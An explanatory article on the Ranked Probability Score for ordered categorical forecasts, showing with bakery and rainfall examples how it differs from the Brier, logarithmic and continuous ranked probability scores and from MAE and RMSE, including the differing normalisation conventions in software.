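# The Ranked Probability Score, and how it differs from MAE and RMSE

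## How does a forecast that gives probabilities differ from one that gives a single value?

The Ranked Probability Score (RPS) measures the accuracy of forecasts that give a probability to each of several ordered outcomes, such as low, medium and high sales. It compares those probabilities with what happened. The meteorologist Edward Epstein introduced it in 1969, and Allan Murphy developed it over the next two years. Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are more familiar measures, but they apply to forecasts that state a single value.

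### One forecast in three forms

Suppose a bakery wants to know how many loaves of rye bread it will sell tomorrow. "22 loaves" is a point forecast, which gives a single value. Most firms use point forecasts, according to Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen in *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of their 2023 textbook on demand forecasting. They object that a bare number conveys "an illusion of certainty". Sales will seldom be exactly 22, and the forecast does not show how far from 22 they might be.

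A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible outcome. (People also speak of a "probabilistic forecast", a looser term that usually covers everything beyond a point forecast, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field.) The baker could put a probability on each number of loaves, or could sort the numbers into a few ordered categories, running from 1 for the lowest to K for the highest. With four categories the forecast might look like this:

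| Category k | Loaves sold | Probability | Cumulative probability P_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10–19 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 20–29 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 30 or more | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The cumulative probability P_k is the probability that the outcome falls in category k or a lower one. It is a running total, so P_2 is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, the chance of selling fewer than 20 loaves. The last entry is always 1. The two columns hold the same information, since subtracting each cumulative probability from the next gives back the original figures (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for category 3). But a running total makes sense only if the categories have a definite order.

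The simplest way to get these probabilities is to count past sales. *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem* (2025) describes a distribution built from the frequencies of daily sales over a recent period. If the bakery sold 20 to 29 loaves on 40 of the last 100 days, that category gets a probability of 0.4. Another method arranges the errors of past forecasts around a point forecast. The textbook chapter *A simple example* shows a probability forecast for one product in one shop, with a set of probability bars for each day of the coming week. Expected sales rise and the bars spread out towards the weekend, so a safety stock that suits a Tuesday is too small for a Saturday.

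The spread matters because people use forecasts to make decisions. In *Choice under uncertainty*, a baker expects to sell 500 bagels, with a standard deviation of 80, so sales fall between roughly 340 and 660 on 95% of days. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for 1.50 dollars. Each unsold bagel loses 10 cents, while each bagel the baker runs short loses 1.40 dollars of profit. The best policy is to bake enough to meet all demand with probability 1.40 / (1.40 + 0.10), or about 93%, which takes 618 bagels under a bell-shaped distribution. Baking the point forecast of 500 would leave the shop short on half of all days, and the baker could not work out the extra 118 from that forecast alone.

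Slow-moving goods give a starker example. Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, compares a Poisson and a negative binomial distribution for a product's daily sales, both with a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0. The chance of selling more than three units is 0.00078 under the Poisson and 0.026 under the negative binomial, about 34 times as high. A shopkeeper who saw only the mean or the median could not tell the two distributions apart, though they call for quite different stock levels. In *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting* (2016), Kolassa concludes that point forecasts alone are not sufficient for inventory control. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) is based on the same view. It combines several predictive distributions, using data on Walmart's sales and on Royal Air Force spare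 parts, and judges the combination by the cost of the resulting decisions as well as by its accuracy.

### Grading a single value

Point forecasts remain common all the same. Reporting rules and market mechanisms often demand one number, as the statistician Tilmann Gneiting observes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), and so does tradition. To grade them, one takes the error of each forecast, that is the forecast minus the outcome, and averages some function of it over many cases. For n forecasts x_1 to x_n and outcomes y_1 to y_n,

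$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

Here are five days at the bakery:

| Day | Forecast | Sold | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 22 | 25 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 19 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 24 | 20 | +4 | 4 | 16 |
| Thursday | 21 | 23 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
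| Friday | 30 | 20 | +10 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | | | | 20 | 130 |

The MAE is 20 / 5 = 4 loaves. The RMSE is √(130 / 5) = √26, or about 5.1 loaves. Both are in loaves, because the square root in the RMSE undoes the squaring of the units.

Averaging the errors with their signs would let positive and negative errors cancel. *Error measures*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of errors of +2 and −2, which would make two poor forecasts look perfect. The MAE drops the sign and weights all errors equally, as EUMeTrain's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE) and Root Mean Squared Error (RMSE)*, a training page for meteorologists, explains. Squaring also removes the sign, but it gives large errors extra weight. Friday accounts for half of the total absolute error and 77% of the total squared error. Many researchers report both the MAE and the RMSE and leave readers to decide which is more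 relevant. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, attributes this habit to lasting confusion about their use.

### Why a distribution needs a scoring rule

Monday's error was easy to find because 22 and 25 are both numbers of loaves, but Monday's predictive distribution was a list of four probabilities, and 25 loaves can't be subtracted from that. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, name this mismatch between a distribution and a single observed number as the basic difficulty in judging such forecasts. One could reduce the distribution to its mean and subtract that, but this discards the spread, which the bagel baker needed. One also can't compare the forecast with the true distribution of Monday's sales, because only one sales figure is ever observed for that day.

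A scoring rule avoids this problem with a formula that takes the whole predictive distribution and the observed outcome and returns one number. Gneiting and colleagues treat that number as a penalty that the forecaster wants to keep small. This report does the same, so lower scores are better, as with MAE and RMSE. Readers should check the direction in each paper they consult. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out that both conventions are in use, and that an influential 2007 paper made higher scores better while most recent work makes lower scores better. They add that "loss function" would be a better name for this kind of score, but that it is too late to change it.

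### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the oldest scoring rule still in common use. The first step is to write the outcome in the same form as the forecast, with a 1 for the category that occurred and a 0 for every other. Monday's 25 loaves fall in category 3, so the outcome becomes 0, 0, 1, 0. Now subtraction is possible, category by category, and it gives 0.1, 0.3, −0.6 and 0.2. These gaps always add up to zero, because the forecast and the coded outcome each add up to 1. So the Brier score squares them first. With p_j for the forecast probability of category j and o_j for the coded outcome,

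$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (p_j - o_j)^2$$

and for Monday this is 0.1² + 0.3² + (0.4 − 1)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.50. The score runs from 0, for a forecaster who gave probability 1 to what happened, to 2, for one who gave probability 1 to something that did not.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, scored ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain, and the average score was 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another and gave a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have averaged 0.42. Brier's score adds the squared gap between probability and outcome for both categories, but many later authors count only one, usually the "yes" category. The two squared gaps are equal, so the shorter version gives exactly half of Brier's figure, as *RCProb* (2026), a paper on machine-learning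 classifiers, explains. It would turn Brier's 0.19 into 0.095. The shorter version is the usual one for two categories, and the scores below use it.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Had the bakery sold 5 loaves on Monday, the same forecast would have scored 1.10; 15 loaves would have given 0.70, and 35 loaves 0.90. The forecast was equally sensible in each case, and only the day's luck differed. *Error measures* makes the same point about point forecasts, where one error isn't enough to tell bad luck from a bad method. It is better to average each forecaster's scores over many forecasts and prefer the forecaster with the lower average. How the averages compare matters more than their level, since an average Brier score of 0.50 may be excellent for one product and dismal for another. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch,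 2017) stresses that scoring rules are designed for comparing forecasts.

### The logarithmic score

The other classic rule, the logarithmic score, uses only the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The score is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Monday's forecast gave 0.4 to category 3, so its score is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the rule to a 1952 paper by Good and note that meteorologists call it the ignorance score. Its minimum is 0, and it grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. This can be a problem in practice, because a single forecast that gives the actual outcome zero probability makes the average score infinite. *RCProb* avoids this by replacing any probability below 10⁻¹⁵ with 10⁻¹⁵ before taking the logarithm, which caps the penalty at about 34.5.

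### What happens when the wrong categories change places

Both rules have a property that is important for forecasts of quantities. Four forecasts for Monday, when the bakery sold 25 loaves, illustrate it. Each gives a probability of 0.4 to the correct category, and they differ only in where they put the remaining 0.6.

| Forecast | 0–9 | 10–19 | 20–29 (occurred) | 30 or more | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
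|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Forecast B is forecast A with the two lowest categories swapped, and both get the same scores. The same is true of C and D, even though C assigned its probability outside the true range to sales just below that range, while D assigned it to hardly any sales.

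The Brier score ignores the order of the categories because it is a sum, and reordering the terms of a sum does not change it. The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to the category that occurred, so it is the same for A and C. The Brier score rises from 0.50 for A to 0.72 for C, where the misplaced probability is all in one category, because squaring penalises one large gap more than several small ones. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) describes this as a preference for spreading probability evenly over the wrong categories.

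Whether that is a fault depends on whether the outcomes are ordered. Suppose the bakery had instead forecast which of its breads would sell best: rye, wheat, spelt or oat. These have no natural order, so a score that changed with the order in which they were listed would be arbitrary. Numbers of loaves are ordered. The range 10–19 is closer to 20–29 than 0–9 is, and a baker who prepared for 15 customers and got 25 turns away fewer people than one who prepared for 5.

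Order is one way in which some categories can be closer together than others. Hilfiker and colleagues observe that in image recognition, mistaking a Golden Retriever for a Labrador is a different kind of error from mistaking it for an elephant, though these categories have no order. They construct a score for categories that form a network, with links between those that are close. When every category is linked to every other, their score reduces to the Brier score. When the categories form a single row, each linked only to the next, it reduces to the RPS, which adds up squared gaps between cumulative probabilities. Cumulative probabilities depend on the order of the categories, which the Brier score ignores. In the bakery example, swapping the probabilities of the two lowest categories turns forecast A into forecast B. The set of four probabilities stays the same, but P_1, the chance of selling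 fewer than 10 loaves, goes from 0.1 to 0.3.

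## How is the Ranked Probability Score calculated?

For K ordered categories, the formula for the RPS is

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (P_k - O_k)^2$$

P_k is the forecast's cumulative probability for category k. O_k is the same running total for the coded outcome, so it is 0 for every category below the one that occurred and 1 from there upwards. A perfect forecast scores 0. (Epstein's original formula looks quite different and gives 1 to the best forecast and 0 to the worst, as *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) sets out.)

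### A rainfall forecast, step by step

Suppose that a forecaster gives tomorrow a 0.1 probability of no rain, 0.3 of light rain, 0.4 of moderate rain and 0.2 of heavy rain, and that moderate rain falls.

| Step | Dry | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Accumulate the forecast (P_k) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Coded outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
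| Accumulate the outcome (O_k) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Square | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |

Adding up the last row gives an RPS of 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.21. The top category always adds zero because both running totals have reached 1 by then, so the sum can stop at K−1. Some authors, including Hilfiker and colleagues, write the sum up to K and get the same number.

If the day had stayed dry, O_k would have been 1 in every column. The gaps would have been −0.9, −0.6 and −0.2, and the RPS would have been 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 1.21, nearly six times the score for moderate rain. Light rain would have given 0.41 and heavy rain 0.81. Many authors divide the score by K−1, here 3, to get the normalised RPS, which is 0.07 for moderate rain and about 0.40 for a dry day.

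The RPS distinguishes the four bakery forecasts, which all gave 0.4 to the category that occurred, the third of four. Forecast A has an RPS of 0.21, and B, which swaps A's probabilities for the two lowest categories, has 0.29. Forecast C put the other 0.6 in a neighbouring category and gets 0.36. Forecast D put it two categories away and gets 0.72, because the misplaced probability leaves a gap of 0.6 at two boundaries instead of one.

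The RPS reaches its maximum of K−1 only if the gap is 1 at every boundary, which happens only when the forecaster is certain of one end of the scale and the outcome falls at the other. When moderate rain falls, the worst possible forecast is certainty of a dry day, which scores 2, below the maximum of 3.

### One Brier score for each boundary

Each boundary between categories corresponds to a yes-or-no question. Will the day stay dry? Will there be light rain at most? Will there be moderate rain at most? The forecaster's probabilities of "yes" are the cumulative probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. If moderate rain falls, the correct answers are no, no and yes, and the shorter, two-category version of the Brier score gives 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04 for the three forecasts. These are the terms of the RPS, so the RPS is a sum of K−1 Brier scores.

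*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) defines the RPS this way. It deals with forecasts of the time until an event, such as a patient's death. To include patients whose event was not observed before the study ended, it replaces the Brier score at each boundary with a modified one and adds up the results as before. In *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) obtain the RPS by applying Brier's multi-category formula to nested categories, each of which contains the one before: dry, light rain or less, moderate rain or less, any amount.

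With two categories there is only one boundary, and the RPS is (p_1 − o_1)², which is the one-term version of the Brier score. If the forecaster gives a dry day a probability of 0.1 and the day stays dry, both scores are 0.81. The two scores are also equal in sports with no draws. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) describes the RPS as the conventional score for sports forecasts, but notes that it reduces to the Brier score for a video game with only two possible results.

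Other two-category scores can replace the Brier score at each boundary. Using the logarithmic score gives what *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to the Python package scoringrules, calls the ranked logarithmic score. For moderate rain, this score is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.8, or about 0.84.

### Sum or average?

Authors and programmers disagree about whether to divide the sum, and by what. In R, a programming language for statistics, the code behind scoringRules' *Ranked Probability Score* returns the undivided sum. So does the function described in scoringutils' *Ranked Probability Score for ordinal outcomes*, where the worst score is K−1, with K being the number of categories. Other R packages divide by K−1. yardstick's *Ranked probability scores for ordinal classification models* explains that cumulative probabilities always end at 1, so one of the K terms is redundant. Pocernich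 also divides by K−1 in *Ranked Probability Score*, the manual page for another R function, and mentions that a standard textbook and a meteorological working group's web page explain the scaling differently.

The Python package xskillscore originally divided the sum by K. In March 2021 its developers removed the limit of 1 on the score, which xskillscore's *Changelog History* lists as a bug fix, and the package now returns the plain sum. For the rainfall forecast, this raises the score from 0.0525 to 0.21. The developers of climpred, which relies on this function, told users to upgrade because the older version was "erroneously limited to [0,1]". Dividing by K changes only the scale of the score, but anyone who compared the rainfall forecast's scores from before and after the upgrade might have thought the forecast had become four times worse.

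A program's documentation does not always make clear whether the program divides the sum by K−1. *Ranked Probability Scores (RPS)*, part of the documentation for the football package penaltyblog, describes a sum of squared differences. One of its examples gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to a home win, a draw and an away win, and the home team wins. The sum is (0.9 − 1)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.01, but the printed score is 0.005, so the program divides by K−1, which is 2 here.

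It is safer to test the program. Give it a forecast that is certain of the lowest category and an outcome in the highest, and the result reveals the convention. These are the values for four categories, along with the two rainfall scores:

| Convention | Moderate rain | Dry day | Test value | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.21 | 1.21 | 3 | scoringRules, scoringutils, xskillscore since 2021 |
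| Divided by K−1 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 1 | yardstick, Pocernich, penaltyblog |
| Divided by K | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 | xskillscore before 2021 |

A test of this kind exposed a fault in the software for the AI Weather Quest, a forecasting competition run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The competition divides temperatures into five categories. In *Question about RPSS Evaluation*, a 2025 forum thread, Peng_Lu reported that a forecast with 100% probability on the lowest category got the same result as one with 100% on the highest. The results differed after a developer rewrote the line that squared and added the gaps. A later post gives the two raw scores as 0.327 and 0.473. Exactly one of these opposite forecasts is wrong at each of the four boundaries, so their sums before any division must add up to 4. The posted scores add up to 0.8, which means that the software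 divided by five, the number of categories.

For a fixed set of categories, the divisor does not affect which forecaster scores better, as long as everyone uses the same one. Published figures can be misleading to compare when their divisors differ. Suppose one paper reports an average of 0.10 for a set of football matches, calculated with yardstick, and another reports 0.16 for the same matches, calculated with scoringRules. The second forecaster did better, because the first figure would be 0.20 as a plain sum.

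Normalising does not make scores comparable between different sets of categories either. If the forecaster had merged light and moderate rain into one category, the forecast would have been 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The RPS would have been 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, or 0.025 normalised, compared with 0.07 before. The weather and the forecaster's beliefs are the same, but the boundary with the largest gap has gone. (The number of categories affects skill scores too.)

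### From categories to a continuous scale

Rainfall is continuous, so any division into categories is partly arbitrary. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does not require categories. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the amount of rain is at most z, and let 1{y ≤ z} equal 1 if the observed amount y is at most z and 0 otherwise. If the category boundaries are z_1, z_2 and so on, each term of the RPS is (F(z_k) − 1{y ≤ z_k})².

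Making the categories finer adds more boundaries and so more terms, and the plain sum grows without limit. To prevent this, multiply each term by the width Δ of a category. Each term is then the area of a thin strip, with the squared gap as its height. As the strips become narrower, their total area approaches an integral:

$$\text{CRPS} = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \sum_k \left(F(z_k) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z_k\}\right)^2 \Delta = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

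Take a forecast under which every amount from 0 to 10 mm is equally likely, so that F(z) = z/10 in that range, and suppose that 3.5 mm falls. The integral is 3.5³/300 + 6.5³/300, or about 1.058 mm. Dividing the range into equal categories gives these approximations:

| Width of each category | Categories | Plain RPS | Plain RPS × width | Normalised RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 mm | 0.250 |
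| 2 mm | 5 | 0.60 | 1.20 mm | 0.150 |
| 1 mm | 10 | 1.05 | 1.05 mm | 0.117 |
| 0.2 mm | 50 | 5.29 | 1.058 mm | 0.108 |

The normalised RPS also approaches a limit, 0.106, which is the CRPS divided by the 10 mm range. The plain RPS in the table keeps growing as thresholds are added, so it must be multiplied by the category width to approach the CRPS. ECMWF's *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025) describes the CRPS as what the RPS becomes with ever more thresholds, which is right only with this multiplication.

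Because of the width, the CRPS has the units of the quantity itself, here millimetres, and an equivalent formula uses absolute errors. *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (2021) calculates it for MetNet-2, a neural network that gives probabilities for 512 rates of rainfall in steps of 0.2 mm per hour. The calculation multiplies the Brier score at each step by 0.2 and adds up the results, and without that factor the total would be five times as large.

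Averaging over forecasts before or after integrating over thresholds gives the same result. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) writes the average CRPS of many forecasts as their average Brier score at each threshold, integrated over all thresholds. A forecaster can therefore plot the Brier score against the threshold to see where the errors arise, which the total score doesn't show. The CRPS summarises overall performance without describing any particular threshold, which ECMWF's guide calls both its major strength and its major weakness. The same is true of the RPS.

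### Categories of unequal width

The plain RPS gives every boundary the same weight. This suits survey answers that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which have an order but no measurable distances between them. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes the RPS as designed for such outcomes, and the manual for scoringRules says that numerical differences between the categories have no meaning.

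Amounts of rain do have measurable distances between them. Suppose that the four categories typically mean 0, 1, 5 and 20 mm. The distances across the three boundaries are then 1, 4 and 15 mm, and multiplying each squared gap by its distance gives a weighted score:

| What happened | Plain RPS | Weighted by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1.21 | 0.81 × 1 + 0.36 × 4 + 0.04 × 15 = 2.85 mm |
| Light rain | 0.41 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.36 × 4 + 0.04 × 15 = 2.05 mm |
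| Moderate rain | 0.21 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.04 × 15 = 1.25 mm |
| Heavy rain | 0.81 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.64 × 15 = 10.25 mm |

The weighted score is the CRPS of a forecast that places its four probabilities on those four amounts. Heavy rain now gives the forecast its worst score by a wide margin, instead of a dry day as under the plain RPS.

Weighting can also change which forecaster scores better. If a rival had forecast 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0, and moderate rain fell, the rival's plain RPS would be 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, worse than the first forecaster's 0.21. The rival's weighted score would be 0.01 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.01 mm, better than the first forecaster's 1.25 mm, because the rival gave no probability to the distant category of heavy rain. If the categories have equal width, every weight is the same and the ranking cannot change.

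Weights can represent things other than distance. scoringrules suggests larger weights for outcomes that do more damage, and the CRPS can be weighted the same way by putting a weight function inside the integral. Someone concerned only with rain above 5 mm could give thresholds below 5 mm zero weight. In the example with 3.5 mm of rain, the score would then be 0.417 mm instead of 1.058 mm.

### Counts with no upper limit

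Product sales have no highest category, but the RPS still works if every whole number is its own category. The sum then has infinitely many terms, but those far above the observed count are negligible because both running totals are close to 1. For example, Kolassa's slow-moving product has Poisson sales averaging 0.4 a day, so the probabilities of selling at most 0, 1 and 2 units are 0.670, 0.938 and 0.992. On a day with no sales, the RPS is 0.330² + 0.062² + 0.008², or about 0.11, and the later terms add less than a millionth in total. Neighbouring counts are one unit apart, so the plain RPS equals the CRPS here. The RPS can't be normalised for such a forecast, because K−1 would be infinite.

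## What do MAE and RMSE reward, and what do they leave out?

A shop sells a speciality loaf mainly to one restaurant. On 60% of days it sells none, on 10% it sells one, and on the 30% of days when the restaurant orders it sells ten. The shopkeeper knows these probabilities but has to write a single number on the order sheet. Mean sales are 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.1 loaves. The median is 0, because the shop sells nothing on more than half of all days. Over a long run of days, four possible forecasts would have these errors:

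| Forecast | MAE | Mean squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 3.10 | 30.10 | 5.49 |
| 1 | 3.30 | 24.90 | 4.99 |
| 3.1 (the mean) | 4.14 | 20.49 | 4.53 |
| 10 | 6.90 | 68.10 | 8.25 |

Forecasting 0 scores better than forecasting 3.1 under MAE but worse under RMSE. Both forecasts come from the same knowledge of the demand probabilities, so neither reflects a better understanding of demand.

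### Why absolute error leads to the median and squared error to the mean

Suppose the shopkeeper raises the forecast from 0 to 0.1. On the 60% of days without sales the absolute error grows by 0.1, and on the other 40% it shrinks by 0.1. On average it grows by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02. For any forecast x and uncertain sales Y, the expected absolute error changes at the rate

$$P(Y \le x) - P(Y > x)$$

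for each unit added to the forecast. The rate is negative as long as sales will probably exceed x, and positive once they probably won't, so the error is smallest at the median. Only the share of outcomes on each side matters, and their distance does not. If the restaurant ordered 100 loaves at a time instead of 10, the best forecast by MAE would still be 0, although average sales would be 30.1 loaves.

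With squared error, distance does matter. Let μ be the mean of Y, and split the error x − Y into (x − μ) + (μ − Y). When one squares this and takes the average, the cross term disappears, because μ − Y averages to zero. That leaves

$$E\left[(x - Y)^2\right] = (x - \mu)^2 + \text{Var}(Y)$$

No point forecast can bring the mean squared error below the variance, which is 20.49 here. Forecasting 0 adds 3.1² = 9.61, which gives the 30.10 in the table, and forecasting the mean adds nothing. Taking the square root does not change the order of the forecasts, so the mean is also best by RMSE.

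The mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal, so the conflict disappears, but sales of slow-moving goods are seldom symmetric. Kolassa considers three products with Poisson sales averaging 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units a day. The median is 0 for all three, so 0 is the best forecast by MAE both for a product that sells an average of one unit every twenty days and for one that sells twelve in the same period. In the paper on retail sales, Kolassa calls the MAE and its scaled variants "inherently unsuitable for count data". Kolassa advises firms that must report the MAE anyway to report the average signed error with it, which would show that the forecasts are too low.

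### How a better forecaster can lose

MAE can rank a worse forecaster of the mean above a better one. Gneiting simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset price in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and forecasts the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest MAE, at 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the statistician.

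The statistician lost because they reported the mean of the price distribution, which is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean. In Gneiting's comparison, a forecaster with the same knowledge who reports the median has an MAE of 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

The same reversal can happen between two serious forecasters, not only when one of them always forecasts 0.05. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulate the lifetimes of 10,000 products. Two of their forecasters know most of each lifetime in advance and predict only the remainder, which averages one month. "Hannah" uses the correct distribution for the remainder, while "Penny" wrongly believes that it averages half a month.

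| What the forecasters report | Score | Hannah | Penny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Squared error | 0.987 | 1.229 |
| Mean | Absolute error | 0.729 | 0.706 |
| Median | Absolute error | 0.686 | 0.754 |

Penny ranks first only under the mismatched pair in the middle row. The remainder has a skewed distribution with a median of about 0.69 months. Hannah adds the correct mean of 1 month, which is 0.31 too high for a median, and Penny adds 0.5, which is only 0.19 too low. Penny's mistake is in the direction that absolute error favours, and a large sample does not correct this. The difference between the two is statistically significant.

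### Choosing between them

Hodson argues that neither MAE nor RMSE is inherently better, and that the choice depends on how the errors are distributed. If errors follow a normal distribution, the probability density of an error e is proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Multiplying these terms over all observations gives the likelihood of the data under a model. This likelihood is highest when the sum of squared errors is lowest, so the model with the lowest RMSE best explains the data. Under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the density is proportional to exp(−|e|/b), where b is the scale. By the same argument, the model with the lowest MAE then best explains the data.

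The dispute is more than two centuries old. Hodson recounts that Ronald Fisher proved in 1920 that squared error was optimal for normal errors, but allowed the astronomer Arthur Eddington to state in a footnote that absolute error often worked better in practice because real observations include some outliers.

This argument applies poorly to the restaurant's loaves because the data are skewed. The normal and Laplace distributions are both symmetric, so the mean and median of each coincide, and the choice of measure affects only how well one estimates that shared value from noisy data. In skewed data the mean and median usually differ, so the choice also determines which of them one estimates. An analyst who treated the restaurant's orders as outliers and switched from RMSE to MAE would change the best forecast from 3.1 loaves to 0.

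*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) studies a family of scores that compromise between squared and absolute error, which are its limiting cases. The ordinary Huber loss grows with the square of small errors and linearly with large ones. If it switches at an error of 2 loaves, the best forecast for the shop is 1 loaf. This is neither the mean nor the median of sales, and the shopkeeper would need a reason to want it.

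It is less clear how often the choice between MAE and RMSE matters in practice. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* compared how forecasting methods rank on average under different measures in a large empirical study, and found only small discrepancies. This is more reassuring for someone choosing a general-purpose method than for someone forecasting a product that sells nothing on most days, because for such a product the forecast that minimizes MAE is very different from the one that minimizes RMSE.

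### Why the target should be announced first

Forecasters are often asked only for their "best prediction". Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who pointed out in 2009 that some people will answer with a mean, others with a median, and others with a high or low figure that reflects their own costs. Comparing these forecasts by MAE or RMSE then partly measures who guessed what the judge wanted. A judge who picks the measure after seeing the forecasts can also choose the winner, which in the loaf example could be either 0 or 3.1.

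Gneiting proposes two remedies. The judge can announce the scoring formula in advance, so that forecasters can work out which number minimises their expected penalty. Or the judge can name the target, such as the mean, and use a score that is "consistent" for it, meaning that reporting the target gives the best expected score. *Consistent Scores*, a software tutorial, illustrates the benefit with rainfall forecasts. If the judge asks for the mean amount and grades by squared error, forecasters have no reason to report anything else. Under absolute error, they would do better to report the median, which is usually lower for rain. If a competition uses both scores, Gneiting thinks participants should be allowed to submit a different forecast for each.

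The organisers of the M5 competition, in which teams forecast Walmart's sales, chose squared errors over absolute errors. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) explains that many of the products sold only sporadically, so absolute errors would have favoured methods with forecasts close to zero, whereas the aim was to forecast average sales. The organisers divided the squared errors by those of a simple benchmark so that they could compare products with different sales volumes.

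They had another reason to want means, though they did not give it as one. Teams submitted forecasts for 30,490 combinations of product and shop, and the organisers added these up to get forecasts for whole shops, states and the company. This works for means but usually not for medians. Suppose that ten shops each have a restaurant customer like the one above, and that the restaurants order independently. The ten median forecasts add up to 0 loaves, so a warehouse that relied on their sum would stock none, even though the mean and median of total sales are both 31.

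*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through a milder case, in which two products each have mean sales of 2 and median sales of 1.678. The medians add up to 3.356, but the median of combined sales is 3.672 if the products sell independently, 3.420 if their sales tend to rise and fall together, and 3.828 if one tends to sell when the other doesn't. The mean of combined sales is 4 in every case. The commentary concludes that forecasts which have to add up should be judged by squared error, unless the distributions are symmetric.

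Forecasters who have a whole predictive distribution can take more than one point forecast from it. *fable.intermittent* (2026), a comparison of methods for products with sporadic demand, takes six numbers from each distribution: the mean, the median and four higher quantiles, such as the level that sales should stay within 97.5% of the time. It scores the mean with a scaled RMSE, the median with a scaled MAE, and each higher quantile with a formula suited to that quantile.

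### The same mean and median, but different forecasts

Even with the right target, both measures leave out most of a predictive distribution. Thorarinsdottir (2021), in *Forecast evaluation II*, writes them as scores for a whole distribution F and an outcome y. Squared error is (mean(F) − y)² and absolute error is |median(F) − y|. Two distributions with the same mean and median therefore get the same scores, however much they differ otherwise.

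Suppose that a bakery receives between one and five orders for wedding cakes each week, and that each number is its own category. A narrow forecast gives the five categories probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. An even forecast gives each of them 0.2. Both have a mean and a median of 3, and these are their scores for every possible outcome:

| Orders | Absolute error, both | Squared error, both | RPS, narrow | RPS, even |
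|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.20 |

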